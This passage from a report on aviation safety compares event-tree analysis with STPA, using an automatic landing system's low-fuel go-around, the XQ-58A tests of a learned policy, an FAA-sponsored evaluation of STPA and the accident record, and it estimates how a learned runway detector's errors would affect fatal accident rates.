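For example, the event tree counts a go-around as a success because the aircraft avoids the consequences of the detector's error, whereas an STPA analysis covers four ways in which the command to go around could be unsafe.

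| How the command could be unsafe | Example for an automatic landing system |
|---|---|
| The system does not give it | The aircraft continues towards a point 30 metres beside the runway |
| The system gives it | The aircraft climbs away with too little fuel for another approach |
| The system gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The aircraft is already too low to stop its descent |
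| The system stops it too soon or continues it too long | The climb ends before the aircraft has cleared high ground |

Bowers and Thomas analyse the low-fuel case for an uncrewed aircraft that lands automatically under a remote operator's supervision. The software cannot measure the crosswind on the ground, so it estimates it from the aircraft's sideways movement through the air at a higher altitude, and abandons the landing at once if the estimate is too high. Suppose the limit is 20 knots, and the software estimates 25 knots at altitude when the wind at the runway is only 10. It abandons a landing that would have been safe, even though the aircraft has too little fuel to try again.

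The remote operator could prevent this by sending a command to force a landing. But the operator knows the ground wind is acceptable and expects the aircraft to land, and the software gives no warning before the aircraft climbs away. If the operator then requests another landing, the software may abandon that one too. This can happen without any sensor or computer failing, and a second computer with the same rule would not prevent it.

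The analysis leads to practical constraints that engineers can test. The software should compare the danger of the crosswind with the danger of running out of fuel, and use a wind measurement from the runway. It should also show the operator that it is evaluating a go-around, and why, while there is still time to intervene.

STPA can be applied without explaining how a neural network reaches its decisions. For the XQ-58A tests, the analysts assumed that the policy could do anything at any time and asked whether the surrounding protections would be sufficient. They found, for instance, that the remote pilot had no direct indication of whether the policy was in control. The design was already fixed, so the team had to rely on changes to test procedures. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) proposes a version of the method that examines the learned component itself and accounts for the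 characteristics of machine learning. It demonstrates this version on cases including an automatic emergency brake.

The best evidence for STPA in aviation comes from an FAA-sponsored project. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) reports that experts from five organisations, including the FAA, EASA and NASA, applied STPA to real systems that had already gone through standard safety assessments. The experts found real flaws that separate teams using existing methods had missed. Most also believed that STPA would have caught the 737 MAX problems more reliably than current practice.

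That second finding is weaker, because the participants were judging accidents that had already happened. Thomas also co-wrote the STPA handbook, so he was not a neutral evaluator. STPA finds dangerous scenarios but does not calculate how often they will occur, so engineers still need an event tree or a similar calculation to compare a design with the 10⁻⁹ ceiling. They can use STPA to find branches missing from the tree.

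### What the accident record supports

Commercial aviation's record is the strongest general evidence that layers can contain failures. IATA counted one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights from 2021 to 2025, compared with one per 3.5 million from 2012 to 2016. Pilots deal with an aircraft malfunction on about one flight in five, according to the NASA study described earlier, so nearly all malfunctions end without a fatal accident. Many would be harmless anyway, but the difference between the malfunction and fatal accident rates is too large to explain without effective design, crews and procedures.

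The record also contradicts Perrow's prediction that the growth of air travel would guarantee catastrophic accidents every month, most of them preventable. IATA's five-year average is six fatal accidents a year, and two accidents caused more than 77 per cent of the deaths on board in 2025. A low accident rate cannot disprove his broader claim, because it allows unavoidable accidents to be rare. He also acknowledged that flying had become very safe.

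The accident record also does not show which protections made flying safer, because engines, training, navigation and airports have all changed. MIT's summary of a January 2026 paper by Leveson attributes much of the decline in accident rates to a systems approach to safety. Supporters of layered defences could cite the same decline as evidence that barriers work. Airlines used both approaches, so the overall accident rate cannot show how much each contributed.

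The record is even weaker evidence about learned components, because today's layers developed around failures of machinery, conventional software and people. A runway detector could make errors that existing warnings do not detect and that crews have never practised handling. The margin for such errors is also small. The event tree gave about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ uncaught errors per approach, with 2 per cent of approaches in fog. If each caused a fatal accident, the detector alone would raise the present fatal accident rate by about 70 per cent.

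Even an increase of that size could take years to appear in the statistics. Suppose 1,000 aircraft with the detector each make 1,500 flights a year. At the present rate, they would have about 1.3 fatal accidents in five years. With the detector's uncaught errors added, they would have about 2.3, a difference that chance could easily hide.
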